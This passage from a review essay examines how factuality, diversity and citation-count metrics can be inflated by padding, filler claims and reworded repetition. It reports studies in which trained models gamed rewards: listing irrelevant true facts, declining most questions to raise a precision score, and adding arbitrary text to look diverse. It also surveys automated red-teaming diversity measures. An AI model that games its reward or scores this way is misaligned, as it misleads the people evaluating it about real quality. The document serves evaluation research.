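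Repetition still gained 2.0 points under the filter, nearly a quarter of the 8.5 points it gained without it. The filter may have missed a few copies, but the score could have risen this much even if the filter caught every copy. The first statement of a fact is new content unless the biography already contains it, and adding one true claim to a list of 25 with a precision of 41% raises the score by about two points.

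More accurate text needs more padding to regain its original score. In the entertainment domain, corruption lowered the score from 81.5% to 72.4%. Adding ten sentences raised it to 76.5%, but it passed the original only with fifty, reaching 82.2%. The filtered score stayed between 71% and 72% throughout.

### Text written to evade the filter

*Core* doesn't test an adaptive attack, which would select sentences that get past the filter. Its tuned models only imitated a fixed set of examples. The researchers released the filter as a Python package, and its entailment model is public, so a scored party could privately test which restatements get through.

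Its check on the entailment model doesn't fill the gap. The researchers ran the filter with three entailment models, found that the scores for individual texts correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, and concluded that the choice of model makes little difference. But the texts were ordinary output from the untuned Mistral, in which most pairs of claims are presumably easy to classify. Models can agree on easy pairs and still fail on pairs chosen because they are hard. All three models also trained on the same kinds of inference data, as their names indicate, so they may well misclassify the same rewordings. And the correlation would stay near 1 even if one model produced scores several points higher than another's for every text.

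Even a perfect entailment test could leave in some of the repetitive sentences. The examples for Kalki Koechlin call her an Indian citizen, an Indian by birth and of Indian descent. These statements overlap heavily, but any one of them can be true of a person without the others, so none entails another and the filter should keep all three. The same goes for the earlier sentences that recombine a few facts. Someone who understood the rule could write more text of this sort without relying on classifier mistakes.

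The researchers acknowledge that the filter is "not guaranteed to guard against all forms of adversarial generation", and that it depends on the accuracy of the entailment and probability models. They also argue that evaluators should adopt adjustments like theirs, especially where models can optimise against the metric. The experiments do not reproduce those conditions, under which adaptive rewriting is most likely.

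### Repeats that the scoring pipeline adds

Repetition can also enter a score through the extraction step alone. The researchers give the example of a description of North Sentinel Island from Mistral's normal output, which the extractor turned into 80 claims. Two are identical ("The Sentinelese are a people"), and two others give the island's width as 0.6 kilometres, one with the words "in total width" added. Adding the filter changed the text's factual precision by more than 80%. FActScore's prompt encourages such lists because it instructs the extractor to list gradually weaker claims, each entailed by the one before.

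Decontextualisation, which rewrites a sentence so that a reader can understand it alone, can also create repeats. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) notes that this step works against decomposition, because it adds information to a sentence while decomposition isolates single facts. The paper found that the choice of strategy affects the scores. If a program adds context before splitting the text, the context can become separate claims. For example, "She moved to Paris in 1891" might become "Marie Curie, the physicist, moved to Paris in 1891". The extractor may then produce one claim about the move and another that Curie was a physicist. If ten sentences each contain one fact and half the facts are true, precision should be 50%. If each rewritten sentence also yields the true claim that Curie was a physicist, 15 of 20 claims are true and precision is 75%.

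If the extractor leaves the added context inside a claim, that claim contains several facts, and it is unclear which of them the verifier should check. Wanner and colleagues therefore propose checking each claim in the context of the added information.

*Core* includes a small human check meant to show that the filter responds to real repetition in normal text. One annotator rated 40 of Mistral's ordinary responses, half of which had lost many claims to the filter and half few. Repetitiveness averaged 2.85 in the first half and 2.80 in the second. With 20 texts in each half, that difference amounts to one rating point on one text. Triviality averaged 1.70 and 1.50, a difference of four points in total. *Core* reports a good correlation with both qualities, but the repetitiveness ratings barely differ between the halves. The overall repetitiveness average of 2.83 is more useful. It is close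 to the rating for a text in which "a few facts are repeated in different forms", so ordinary responses evidently contain enough repetition for merging to matter without any attack.

### Neutral phrases that raise scores

Padding that makes no claim about the subject can raise some factuality scores. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, two researchers at Northeastern University tested six metrics that compare a summary with its source document. They searched the highest-scoring fifth of summaries for unusually frequent word pairs and took the phrase "the document discusses" from these. They also wrote a sentence stating that the summary entails the information in the document.

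Appending either phrase raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15 on most of the specialised metrics, about as much as correcting a factual error did. In one hand-picked example, adding "The document discusses" to a claim that water has a "structural memory" raised its score from 0.005 to 0.49 on MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against documents. On four of the metrics, the phrases alone scored over 0.2 higher than the summaries they replaced. These increases were often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones.

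In a test closer to adding filler claims, the same researchers appended random sentences from the source document to summaries that contained errors. These sentences were consistent with the source but didn't correct the errors. Scores on four of the six metrics rose disproportionately, in many cases by at least as much as when the error was fixed.

Neither test involves merging, because these metrics rate a summary's consistency instead of counting its distinct claims. But unlike the main experiment in *Core*, the tests use wording chosen by looking at what the metric had already scored highly. When GPT-4o-mini was prompted to rate consistency directly, the neutral phrases barely changed its ratings. But it sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the source contained false information, it rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in about 3% of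 cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate.

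## Training experiments: does optimisation find the weakness?

The models in *Core* learned to repeat themselves from examples, but developers who want more factual models often train them directly on a score. In reinforcement learning, a model answers a prompt several times and a program gives each answer a score, called a reward. Training then makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely, even if padding raised their scores.

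### A reward built on claim counts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained a model this way with VeriScore as the scorer. If an answer has T claims and S of them are supported, its reward is

S / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + S) + μ · B,

where B is 1 if a language-model judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 if not. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second term rewards detail, the third rewards relevance and general quality, and λ and μ are their weights.

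Even the first term alone favours longer lists. At a precision of 80%, ten claims score 8/11, or 0.727, and 40 claims score 32/41, or 0.780. That effect is small, and the term can't exceed 0.8 at that precision. Adding only safe claims raises it much more. With thirty extra true claims, whether or not they are copies, the ten-claim answer scores 38/41, or 0.927.

Training compares four answers to the same prompt. Suppose three earn 0.727 each, and the fourth is the same except that it ends with five true generalities, which raise its score to 13/16, or 0.813. The average is 0.749, so training makes the padded answer more likely and the other three less likely. This can start as long as the model occasionally produces such an ending by chance.

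The relevance term is meant to prevent this, but in the main version its weight is only 0.1. Seven extra true claims raise the first term of the ten-claim answer by 0.106, which is more than the answer loses if the judge no longer approves it. Reworded copies may also keep the judge's approval, since a copy of a relevant claim is still on topic.

### Reward hacking in the original experiments

In early experiments, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that few details about his work were available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. They call this reward hacking, meaning that the reward rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. They also describe the opposite problem, in which a model trained on precision alone gives short answers with few facts.

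They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with different versions of the reward and tested each version on six sets of factual questions. The table shows the averages. Precision and win rate are percentages, and the claim columns show counts per answer. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
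|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The second and third rows look most like padding. Adding the detail term brought 8.3 more supported claims per answer and only 0.4 more unsupported ones, so about 95% of the net increase was supported. A model that added harder facts about the subject would probably have made more mistakes. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found more general statements that were true but less pertinent. But at a weight of 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, which is surprisingly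 little for such a large change, so part of the gap may be chance variation between training runs.

With the relevance term, the model kept nearly all of its gain in precision, and GPT-4o preferred its answers slightly more often than not. Raising the detail weight to 0.1 added 15.2 supported claims but also 6.2 unsupported ones. About 71% of the added claims were therefore supported, close to the model's overall precision, so they look less like safe filler. The win rate still fell below 50%, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a return of reward hacking.

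A low win rate isn't enough to show that answers are padded. Another model, trained on pairs of answers chosen for a difference in precision, won only 37.8% of comparisons with just 25.7 supported claims per answer. None of the measures in the table counts repeated claims, so some of the extra supported claims could be repeats.

The final tests used different models for extraction and verification than the training reward did, which is a reasonable check against a model learning one verifier's quirks. But if neither scoring setup merges repeated claims, a reworded copy of a claim raises the score in both.

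### The reproduction

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reruns this method, which it calls FactGRPO, and four others. The paper first repeats each method in its original setting as closely as the published materials allow, then trains all five on Llama 3.1 8B and compares them on the same tests, including 495 biography prompts and 253 factual requests from Alpaca-Fact. It did not fully reproduce any method's published results.

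Under ordinary VeriScore, no method significantly improved on the original model's precision or F1@K. After a language model filtered out irrelevant claims, FactGRPO's F1@K on biographies was significantly higher, by 0.017, when K was 20, but the difference was no longer significant when K was 23.

FactGRPO's reward encourages filler claims the most directly of any method's. Yet among the methods that answer at length, where 36% to 46% of biography responses (178 to 223 of 490) contain at least one filler claim, FactGRPO is at the bottom of the range, at 36%. The effect of removing irrelevant claims follows a similar pattern. All values below are precision in percent.

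| Model | Biographies, all claims | Biographies, relevant claims | Alpaca-Fact, all claims | Alpaca-Fact, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.1 | 28.3 | 61.8 | 49.1 |
| FLAME | 33.8 | 29.4 | 62.1 | 50.0 |
| FactAlign | 34.3 | 28.4 | 59.8 | 48.4 |
| KnowRL | 28.1 | 23.7 | 58.2 | 47.1 |
| FactGRPO | 34.2 | 30.1 | 62.4 | 47.1 |

The fifth method, FAITH, is missing because its training produced one-word answers. Precision falls by 4 to 15 points for the trained models. On biographies, however, the original model loses 6.8 points, more than any trained model, and FactGRPO loses the least. FactGRPO loses the most on Alpaca-Fact, 15.3 points against the original model's 12.7, but a gap of 2.6 points on one of two test sets is weak evidence that training added filler.

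All the falls are probably too large, because the filter seems to remove too many claims. Two people labelled 300 claims. Where they agreed, they confirmed 99% of the filter's decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one.

The rerun also lasted only 400 steps, about 11% of the published number, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The average reward was 0.704 over the first 80 steps and 0.718 over the last 80, a rise much smaller than the variation between batches. Reinforcement learning had hardly altered the model, so the rerun can't show whether the full training would have made filler more common.

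The reward is higher for responses with more filler. One prompt asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. The first term of the reward came to 0.93, which is possible only with at least 13 supported claims. If the model had stopped after saying it had no information, there would probably have been no claims to extract, and the term would have been zero. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84.

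These answers come from a first run that mistakenly omitted the relevance term, but restoring it changed little. The judge preferred the new model's answers about a third of the time, so the term added only about 0.03 to the average reward.

The reproduction has a much clearer case of training that raised a score without improving the answers, although the cause was refusals rather than padded answers. The published KnowRL model scored 5.71% on 500 short factual questions, up from 2.00% for the model it started from. The score is the percentage of answered questions that are correct, and the share of questions declined had risen from 10% to 93%. The score therefore rose even though the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. KnowRL's reward gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining, so declining has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being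 right is below two thirds.

### Filler claims and copies

The facts about garden designers are filler, but they aren't copies of one another, so even perfect merging of duplicates would keep them all. A relevance filter would remove them but keep the second version of a relevant claim. A high rate of filler is therefore weak evidence of how often a model repeats itself.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* gives one clear example of near-duplicate claims. VeriScore extracted two claims from a FactAlign biography, that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was "a community leader" and that she was "an community leader", and counted both as supported. The grammatical error suggests an accident, perhaps in extraction, more than a trick for raising the score. The paper does not report how often such duplicates occur.

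FactAlign labels a response as desirable if its F1@100 is above the model's own average, a rule that rewards long lists of supported claims. The reproduction trained a small model, gemma-2b, on such labels for three rounds. The share of responses that contained the same sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%, and the number of claims per hundred words rose from 7.7 to 10.0.

So training on a count-based score need not increase verbatim repetition. But F1@100 fell in this run, from 0.428 to 0.401, so the run doesn't show which shortcuts a model would take if training did raise its score. Counting identical sentences also misses reworded ones. The published FactAlign model, which did raise its score, made about as many claims per response as the model it was trained from (45 against 46), and more of them were supported. This is evidence that it didn't raise its score simply by lengthening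 its responses, although a model could also keep the total steady while replacing doubtful claims with copies of safe ones.

### Rewards for different answers

Without a merging step, a factuality reward gives a model no reason to reword a copy, because an identical sentence would count just as much. A diversity reward does give it a reason to make similar answers look different. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) trains models with such a reward, using a method called DQO.

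For each prompt, the model writes several answers, usually four, and an encoder turns each into a vector of length 1. The similarities between all pairs form a matrix L. The diversity score is the determinant of L, which is the squared volume of the shape the vectors span. For two answers with similarity c, the score is 1 − c², so identical answers score 0 and answers with perpendicular vectors score 1. Training uses the logarithm of the determinant of L + I, where I is the identity matrix, because the logarithm of a determinant near zero is hugely negative. For two answers, this is log(4 − c²).

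Chen and colleagues first combined this term with a reward for a correct final answer on school maths problems. The model learned to solve the problem and then add random or irrelevant text. For example, if unrelated endings reduce the similarity between two correct solutions from 0.95 to 0.6, the diversity term rises from 1.13 to 1.29 and the reward for correctness stays the same.

This is closer to evading a merge than the garden-designer answers are. For an evaluator counting distinct solutions, two answers with the same solution and different irrelevant endings would be copies, but a comparison of whole answers would miss this because the endings differ. But the model increased the distance between answers by adding text, not by rewording the solution. The reward also measured distance on a continuous scale, with no decision about whether to merge two answers. Chen and colleagues switched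 to a reward model that rates the quality of the whole response, and they list this vulnerability among the method's limitations.

A smaller test involved undisguised repetition. Models were trained to recommend a city to visit, with a short reason, and each was sampled 100 times. The model trained on quality alone named Tokyo 97 times. The model rewarded for the average distance between pairs of answers named New Orleans 48 times, Asheville 37 times and two other cities in the remaining 15 answers. The model rewarded using the determinant named eleven cities, although 45 of its answers were Budapest.

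A model can raise some diversity scores, such as average distance, while most of its answers remain copies, because distance between groups can make up for repetition within them. If distance is one minus the cosine, two pairs of identical answers whose vectors point in opposite directions have an average distance of 1.33, while four answers with mutually perpendicular vectors average 1. The determinant reverses this ranking, giving the first set 0 and the second 1.

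### Superficial difference in MoDA

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces another method, MoDA, in which one model answers each prompt six times under numbered roles (such as "You are role 1"). An answer's diversity reward depends on its distance from the most similar of the other five, and only answers of sufficient quality receive it. According to the paper, one way a model could exploit a reward for diversity alone is to give superficially different responses. The paper gives this as a reason for the design but does not measure how often it happens.

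The MoDA paper reports that without a penalty for mixing languages, the model sometimes exploited the reward by mixing them, which lowered quality. Repeating an answer in another language could hide the repetition, as Chinese rewordings did from an English encoder in Yang and colleagues' tests. But the MoDA experiments don't show whether the mixed-language answers repeated one another's content.

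In another run, a model learned to open its answers with phrases such as "As a model...". Removing them raised its quality score on NoveltyBench from 2.74 to 3.30. The paper attributes these openings to the quality reward, which favours long answers, so this padding probably did not come from optimising for diversity. A version of MoDA trained only for diversity got the highest diversity scores. Its accuracy on general tests collapsed when it answered under the numbered roles, so at least some of its variety replaced correct content.

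The complete method did produce real differences in some cases. When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original. When asked for a well-received book, the original model recommended *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times, in slightly different words each time. After training, the six roles named six different books, although four of the titles contain the word "night". These are selected examples, and a question with a one-word answer leaves little room for superficial variation.

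The averages are less conclusive. Besides embedding distance, *Forty Shades of Blue* uses a classifier trained on entailment labels to estimate how different two answers are. For Qwen3-8B without a reasoning step, training with MoDA raised the average embedding distance from 0.164 to 0.419, but the classifier's score only from 0.427 to 0.482. A competing method, DARLING, scored almost the same on the classifier (0.477) with an embedding distance of 0.312. We would expect these results if part of MoDA's extra distance were superficial, but they could equally arise because the classifier's scores all lie in a narrow range. Nobody sorted the answers by meaning to check which explanation is right.

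### How far the evidence goes

These experiments moderately support the idea that optimisation leads to padding. The maths experiment is the most direct evidence, since the model learned to add text that served no purpose except to raise its diversity score. For claim counts, the best evidence is that win rate fell as claims became more numerous and safer, and that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found irrelevant statements on inspection. A stronger test would measure the share of filler before and after a full training run.

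The evidence for paraphrase evasion is much weaker. No experiment here establishes that a model learned to reword a claim so that it would count twice. The factuality rewards are very unlikely to have taught this, because they had no duplicate check to evade. A test would need a reward that merges duplicate claims before counting them, training that raises that reward, and people to count the duplicates that remain after merging.

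## Counts in use: red-team diversity and research-report citations

Reworded repetition could inflate two kinds of published scores. Red-teaming studies measure how varied a set of attacks is, and tests of research agents count the supported citations in a report.

Red-teaming searches for inputs that make a model fail, for instance by producing harmful text. The attacker, who may be a person or another model, writes the inputs, and a classifier usually decides which ones succeeded. A developer wants to find many different weaknesses, but an attacker that has found one can submit it in hundreds of wordings. If they all succeed, the total looks like broad coverage. Researchers therefore report a measure of diversity alongside the success rate, but the attacker's wording affects that measure too.

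### Three measures of diversity

Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a machine translation metric that measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. It scores each text against all the others in its set and averages the results, so a lower value means more varied wording. Mean embedding distance is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of all pairs of texts. A category count is the number of different labels that occur when each attack is labeled, for example by type of harm.

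A harmless example shows how these measures treat copies. Suppose a tester is looking for questions that a chatbot gets wrong, and the chatbot believes that 2100 is a leap year. The tester could write one question in four wordings:

- How many days does February 2100 have?
- Give the length of February 2100 in days.
- What is the day count for February in the year 2100?
- The second month of 2100 lasts how long?

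Or the tester could write four different questions on one pattern:

- How many days are there in February 2100?
- How many letters are there in "strawberry"?
- How many countries are there in Africa?
- How many grams are there in an ounce?

The table uses a simplified Self-BLEU, the average share of a question's two-word sequences that also occur in the other questions. The embedding distances are invented but plausible.

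| Set of four | Simplified Self-BLEU | Mean embedding distance | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, repeated word for word | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| One question, four wordings | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Four questions, one pattern | 0.46 | 0.50 | 4 |

Self-BLEU rates the reworded copies as the most varied set, although all four test the same mistake. Embedding distance ranks the sets correctly but still gives the reworded copies some credit for variety. Because it is an average, it doesn't grow with the number of copies. A thousand rewordings at an average distance of 0.15 would still score 0.15. Rewording therefore limits how far repetition lowers this score, whereas it can keep raising a distinct count.

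The category count treats the copies correctly as long as the categories are subjects. If the categories were sentence types, the reworded set would cover two (questions and instructions) and the varied set only one.

### Novelty as a reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to produce attackers that find a few successful attacks and repeat them. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues tried to prevent this by making novelty part of the reward in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024). They penalised each attack for its Self-BLEU and cosine similarity, both measured against every attack from earlier in training. They added the similarity term because Self-BLEU measures a text's form, not its meaning.

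Their attacker found about as many successful tests as ordinary reinforcement learning on one task and more on another, and it scored higher for diversity on both measures. But it had been trained with the same two kinds of measure as rewards, so its diversity scores would have risen whether it found new weaknesses or only new wordings of the same attacks. Rewarding low Self-BLEU alone also raised embedding diversity, which is consistent with either explanation.

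The similarity penalty is also weak against an occasional copy, because it adds up the similarities to all earlier attacks. If there are 100 earlier attacks and a new one has similarity 0.3 to each, the total is 30. An exact copy of one of them, with similarity 0.3 to the other 99, totals 30.7. The penalty becomes substantial only once the memory contains many copies of the same attack.

The method found 196 prompts to which Llama 2 7B Chat gave responses that a classifier rated toxic, although the model had given no toxic responses in its developer's published test. Hong and colleagues print four examples, about becoming a doctor, a Chinese cook, what children can do for their parents, and college football. In all four responses, the model politely insists that the question rests on something impossible or unreal. The four prompts have little in common, but a developer might reasonably treat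 the responses as one failure. Neither these selected examples nor any measure of distance between prompts can show how many weaknesses the 196 prompts represent.

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) encountered superficial variation in their OpenAI paper, *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. A language model first generates varied goals, and the attacker then makes several attempts at each one. The attacker gets a higher reward if an attempt differs from the most similar earlier attempt. This rule penalises a single copy much more heavily than a sum over all earlier attacks does.

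Beutel and colleagues found that the attacker could easily raise its diversity by adding arbitrary text, so they introduced a length penalty. The total reward is a product of several parts, and the length part never falls below 0.5, so padding can reduce an attack's reward by at most half. This is the clearest report of inflated diversity in red-teaming. But they mention the problem to justify the penalty, don't report how much padding raised diversity, and describe added text rather than paraphrase.

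They also noticed that attacks with different goals often followed the same pattern, so they removed the part of each embedding that reflects the goal and computed a separate "style diversity" from the remainder. The table shows their results on a task where the attacker tried to make GPT-4 Turbo produce unsafe text. Diversity is mean embedding distance.

| Attacker | Diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
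|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Rewarded for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Curiosity rewards | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Rewarded for success and for following varied goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| The same, plus difference from earlier attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| The same, plus difference in style only | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Beutel and colleagues say that the curiosity attacker had "seemingly high diversity by our metrics" but that its attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader. The mismatch looks smaller in their own figure, where the curiosity attacker, at 0.08, is more diverse than the one rewarded only for success but less diverse than all the others. In the last two rows, as in Hong and colleagues' results, each attacker scored higher on the kind of diversity it was trained for.

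A second task gives a better example of a score that doesn't detect repetition. One attacker was trained without a reward for differing from its earlier attempts, and it wrote mostly the same attack each time it retried a goal. Its diversity score was still 0.21, compared with 0.20 for the attackers trained with that reward. This is probably because the score compares attacks made at the same step on different goals, so repeating an attack on one goal doesn't lower it.

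Counting goals would also have been misleading. On the unsafe-text task, the trained attackers in the last three rows of the table succeeded in 79% to 89% of attempts by the general standard, but met the assigned goal in only 3% to 15%. An evaluator who counted the assigned goals as categories would overstate the attacks' coverage.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* that two prompts can be far apart in edit distance or embedding distance without differing in attack style or in the kind of harm they lead to. They instead sort attacks into a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 styles, keep the most harmful result in each of the 154 cells, and report the share of cells filled. Thirty reworded attacks that all land in one cell would fill less than 1% of the grid.

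They explain why distance can mislead but not how often it does. The count of filled cells in the grid can also be inflated. Several of the styles are defined by surface wording, so a reworded copy can correctly fill a second cell. A prompt also fills an empty cell even if it hardly succeeds, although Wang and colleagues report a second score that adds up the harmfulness of the results. A language model assigns the styles, so its mistakes can fill cells too.

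Embedding distances are still in use. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite test prompts in the style of an invented person, and report a diversity score and embedding distances alongside the success rate. A persona changes a prompt's tone and vocabulary as well as its content, so some of the distance between prompts may come from tone. They claim only that success rose while diversity held steady, but diversity could hold steady even if the prompts exposed a narrower set of weaknesses, as long as their language became more varied.

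### An attacker that narrowed as it improved

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tracked embedding distance while training an attacker, Qwen2.5-14B, against a defender, Phi-4-mini, both open models. Each round trained the attacker twice and the defender once. The attacker's reward was 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise, with no reward for diversity. After each of its updates, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful behaviours it had not trained on.

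Let d_b(u) be the mean cosine distance between the attacks for behaviour b after update u. Attack diversity retention compares these distances with those of the untrained attacker:

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0).

A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.75 means a quarter of the spread has gone. The measure compares attacks only within each behaviour, so differences among the 26 behaviours can't raise an attacker's score. But it includes failed attacks if they are of reasonable length and don't open with a refusal.

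After 12 rounds, the attacks had become more alike, with retention at 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 in the three runs. Over the same period, the share of behaviours for which the attacker's first attack succeeded against the original defender rose from 4% to 85% in Run 1, from 0% to 58% in Run 2, and from 0% to 77% in Run 3.

Early retention readings were very different, reaching 1.41 after one update in Run 1 and 1.66 after two in Run 2. Six updates after that peak, Run 2's first-attempt success rate was still only 4%, so the extra spread came from attacks that mostly failed. Anyone looking only at the diversity score at that point would have concluded that training was broadening the attacker's range.

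Even before training, longer attacks on the same behaviour were closer together in embedding space. The mean distance was 0.24 to 0.26 for the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 to 0.21 for the longest third. During training, the average attack grew to 1.89, 1.16 and 2.07 times its original length in the three runs, which could lower retention without any loss of variety. After completing the original design, Tava therefore added a check that sorts pairs of attacks into three bands by length and compares distances only within each band.

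| Round | Run 1 | Run 1, length-matched | Run 2 | Run 2, length-matched | Run 3 | Run 3, length-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.08 | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.755 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

At round 12, matching for length removes about a fifth to a quarter of the measured loss. The 95% intervals for the matched values all lie below 1, so some narrowing remains. But their upper ends are 0.84, 0.751 and 0.80, all above the 0.75 threshold for reduced diversity that Tava had set in advance. None of the three runs would therefore meet the threshold on the matched measure, though all three met it on the original.

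In the middle of Run 3, at rounds 4 and 8, the original measure shows a loss of 21% and the length-matched one a loss of 1%, so nearly all of the apparent narrowing there could be an effect of length. The matching is also incomplete, because the longest band has no upper limit and contains at least 92% of the trained pairs in Runs 1 and 3 in the second half of training, so the true effect of length could be larger than the check suggests.

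Beutel and colleagues found that extra text raised measured diversity, but here longer attacks have smaller embedding distances. The findings are compatible because arbitrary text that differs between attacks pushes embeddings apart, while longer treatments of the same subject probably have more in common. Length can therefore bias embedding distance in either direction, depending on what the added text contains.

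Tava also counted near-duplicates, defined as pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Their share rose from 4.5% to 21%, from 3.0% to 19%, and from 0% to 13%. Even at the end, most pairs counted as distinct. As Tava notes, paraphrases of a single template can fall below the 0.95 cut-off, and nobody counted the templates. An evaluator who removed near-duplicates could still be left with mostly rewordings.

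It is also hard to tell from retention what kind of narrowing took place. Tava sorted successful attacks into seven families by their embedding similarity to short descriptions. Final retention was the same in Runs 1 and 3, but the mix of families differed. One family accounted for 79% of successes at the end of Run 1. In Run 3, the same family accounted for 32%, and three others had between 17% and 30% each. The labels are rough and come from the same encoder as the distances, but they suggest that very different mixtures of attacks can produce similar scores.

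The evidence for the narrowing is limited because all three runs used the same 26 behaviours and Tava decided to stop training after seeing results that were already below the limit. More importantly for inflation, the attacker was not rewarded for looking diverse. The runs show that length affects the measure and that a near-duplicate filter leaves most attacks in place, but they do not show that an attacker learned to exploit either fact. If a developer did reward retention, rewording would be an obvious way to raise it, as it was for the story measures that *GENIE* tested.

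### Effective citations

Research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, test them on 100 tasks from 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. One part of the benchmark compares the quality of each report with that of a reference report. The other part counts citations:

1. A judge model extracts each statement together with the web address it cites.
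2. Where several statements cite the same address and describe exactly the same fact, the judge keeps one.
3. A program retrieves each cited page, and the judge decides whether it supports the statement.
4. Citation accuracy is the share of the remaining pairs that pass, and effective citations is the average number per task that pass.

Suppose a report contains these four statements, all of them supported:

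- The bridge opened in 1932. (page A)
- The bridge has been open since 1932. (page A)
- The bridge opened in 1932. (page B)
- The steel bridge opened in 1932. (page A)

A judge that follows the rule perfectly merges the first two and keeps the others, because the third cites a different page and the fourth adds that the bridge is steel. The report gets three effective citations for two facts. Citing ten more pages for the opening date would add ten more effective citations.

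Merging only statements that cite the same URL keeps the number of comparisons low, but claims repeated with different sources are never checked for duplication. An agent could therefore raise its count without rewording anything, by repeating a sentence with a new link each time, or by attaching several links to one sentence if the judge extracts each as a separate pair. Adding details to a repeated statement works even with a single source, as it does when duplicates are identified by bidirectional entailment. Reworded copies that cite the same page raise the count only if the duplicate check fails to merge them.

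Whether citing a second source inflates a score depends on what the score is meant to measure. A citation count could reasonably include independent confirmation, which is valuable. But Du and colleagues describe effective citations as measuring the amount of valuable, supported information, and a second page that only confirms the first adds no information. If both pages reprint the same press release, the second doesn't provide independent confirmation either.

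Gemini Deep Research averaged 111.21 effective citations per task, compared with 40.79 for OpenAI Deep Research and 31.26 for Perplexity Deep Research. Du and colleagues point out that Gemini's reports also scored highest for comprehensiveness. Gemini may well have found more information, but the comprehensiveness score is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the reference reports used in the quality scoring also came from Gemini Deep Research. The citation count alone can't distinguish more information from more sources per fact, and it isn't evidence that the agent padded its reports.

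### Criticism from 2026

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Graphs*, question the benchmark's practice of checking citations one at a time. Their agent, DualGraph, keeps a network of the facts and relations it has found and uses gaps in the network to choose its next searches. With GPT-5 as the underlying model, adding the network raised effective citations from 66.06 to 79.65 but lowered citation accuracy from 61.15% to 57.55%.

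Dividing effective citations by accuracy gives roughly 108 statement–page pairs per report without the network and 138 with it. Only about 45% of the 30 extra pairs were supported. Shi and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy mainly to claims that combine several sources, which fail the check because no single page supports the whole claim. This explanation favours their system, but it does follow from the scoring procedure.

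Together with the duplicate rule, this means the count can favour redundant sourcing over synthesis, which is supposed to be the purpose of a research report. An agent can earn three effective citations by citing three pages that each state the same simple fact. If it instead combines one fact from each of three pages into a new conclusion, it may earn none.

Shi and colleagues also took the commercial agents' reports from the benchmark and scored them again, so that one judge model had assessed every system. The counts fell sharply:

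| Agent | Effective citations, Du and colleagues | Effective citations, Shi and colleagues | Accuracy, Du and colleagues | Accuracy, Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 111.21 | 53.38 | 81.44% | 72.11% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 40.79 | 31.70 | 77.96% | 73.18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 32.48 | 24.51 | 93.68% | 87.32% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 31.26 | 21.69 | 90.24% | 76.03% |
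| Grok Deeper Search | 8.15 | 7.28 | 83.59% | 68.47% |

Gemini's lead over OpenAI shrank from 2.7 times to 1.7 times. By the same rough division, Gemini's reports fell from about 137 pairs to 74, so most of the drop came before the support check, in extraction or merging. If the reports were the same in both evaluations, the second judge either merged many more statements, which would mean the original count included many repeats, or extracted far fewer, which would mean the new count misses real citations. The published totals aren't enough to tell which happened, but they show that a count can halve without any change in what the agent wrote.

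### Scoring redundancy separately

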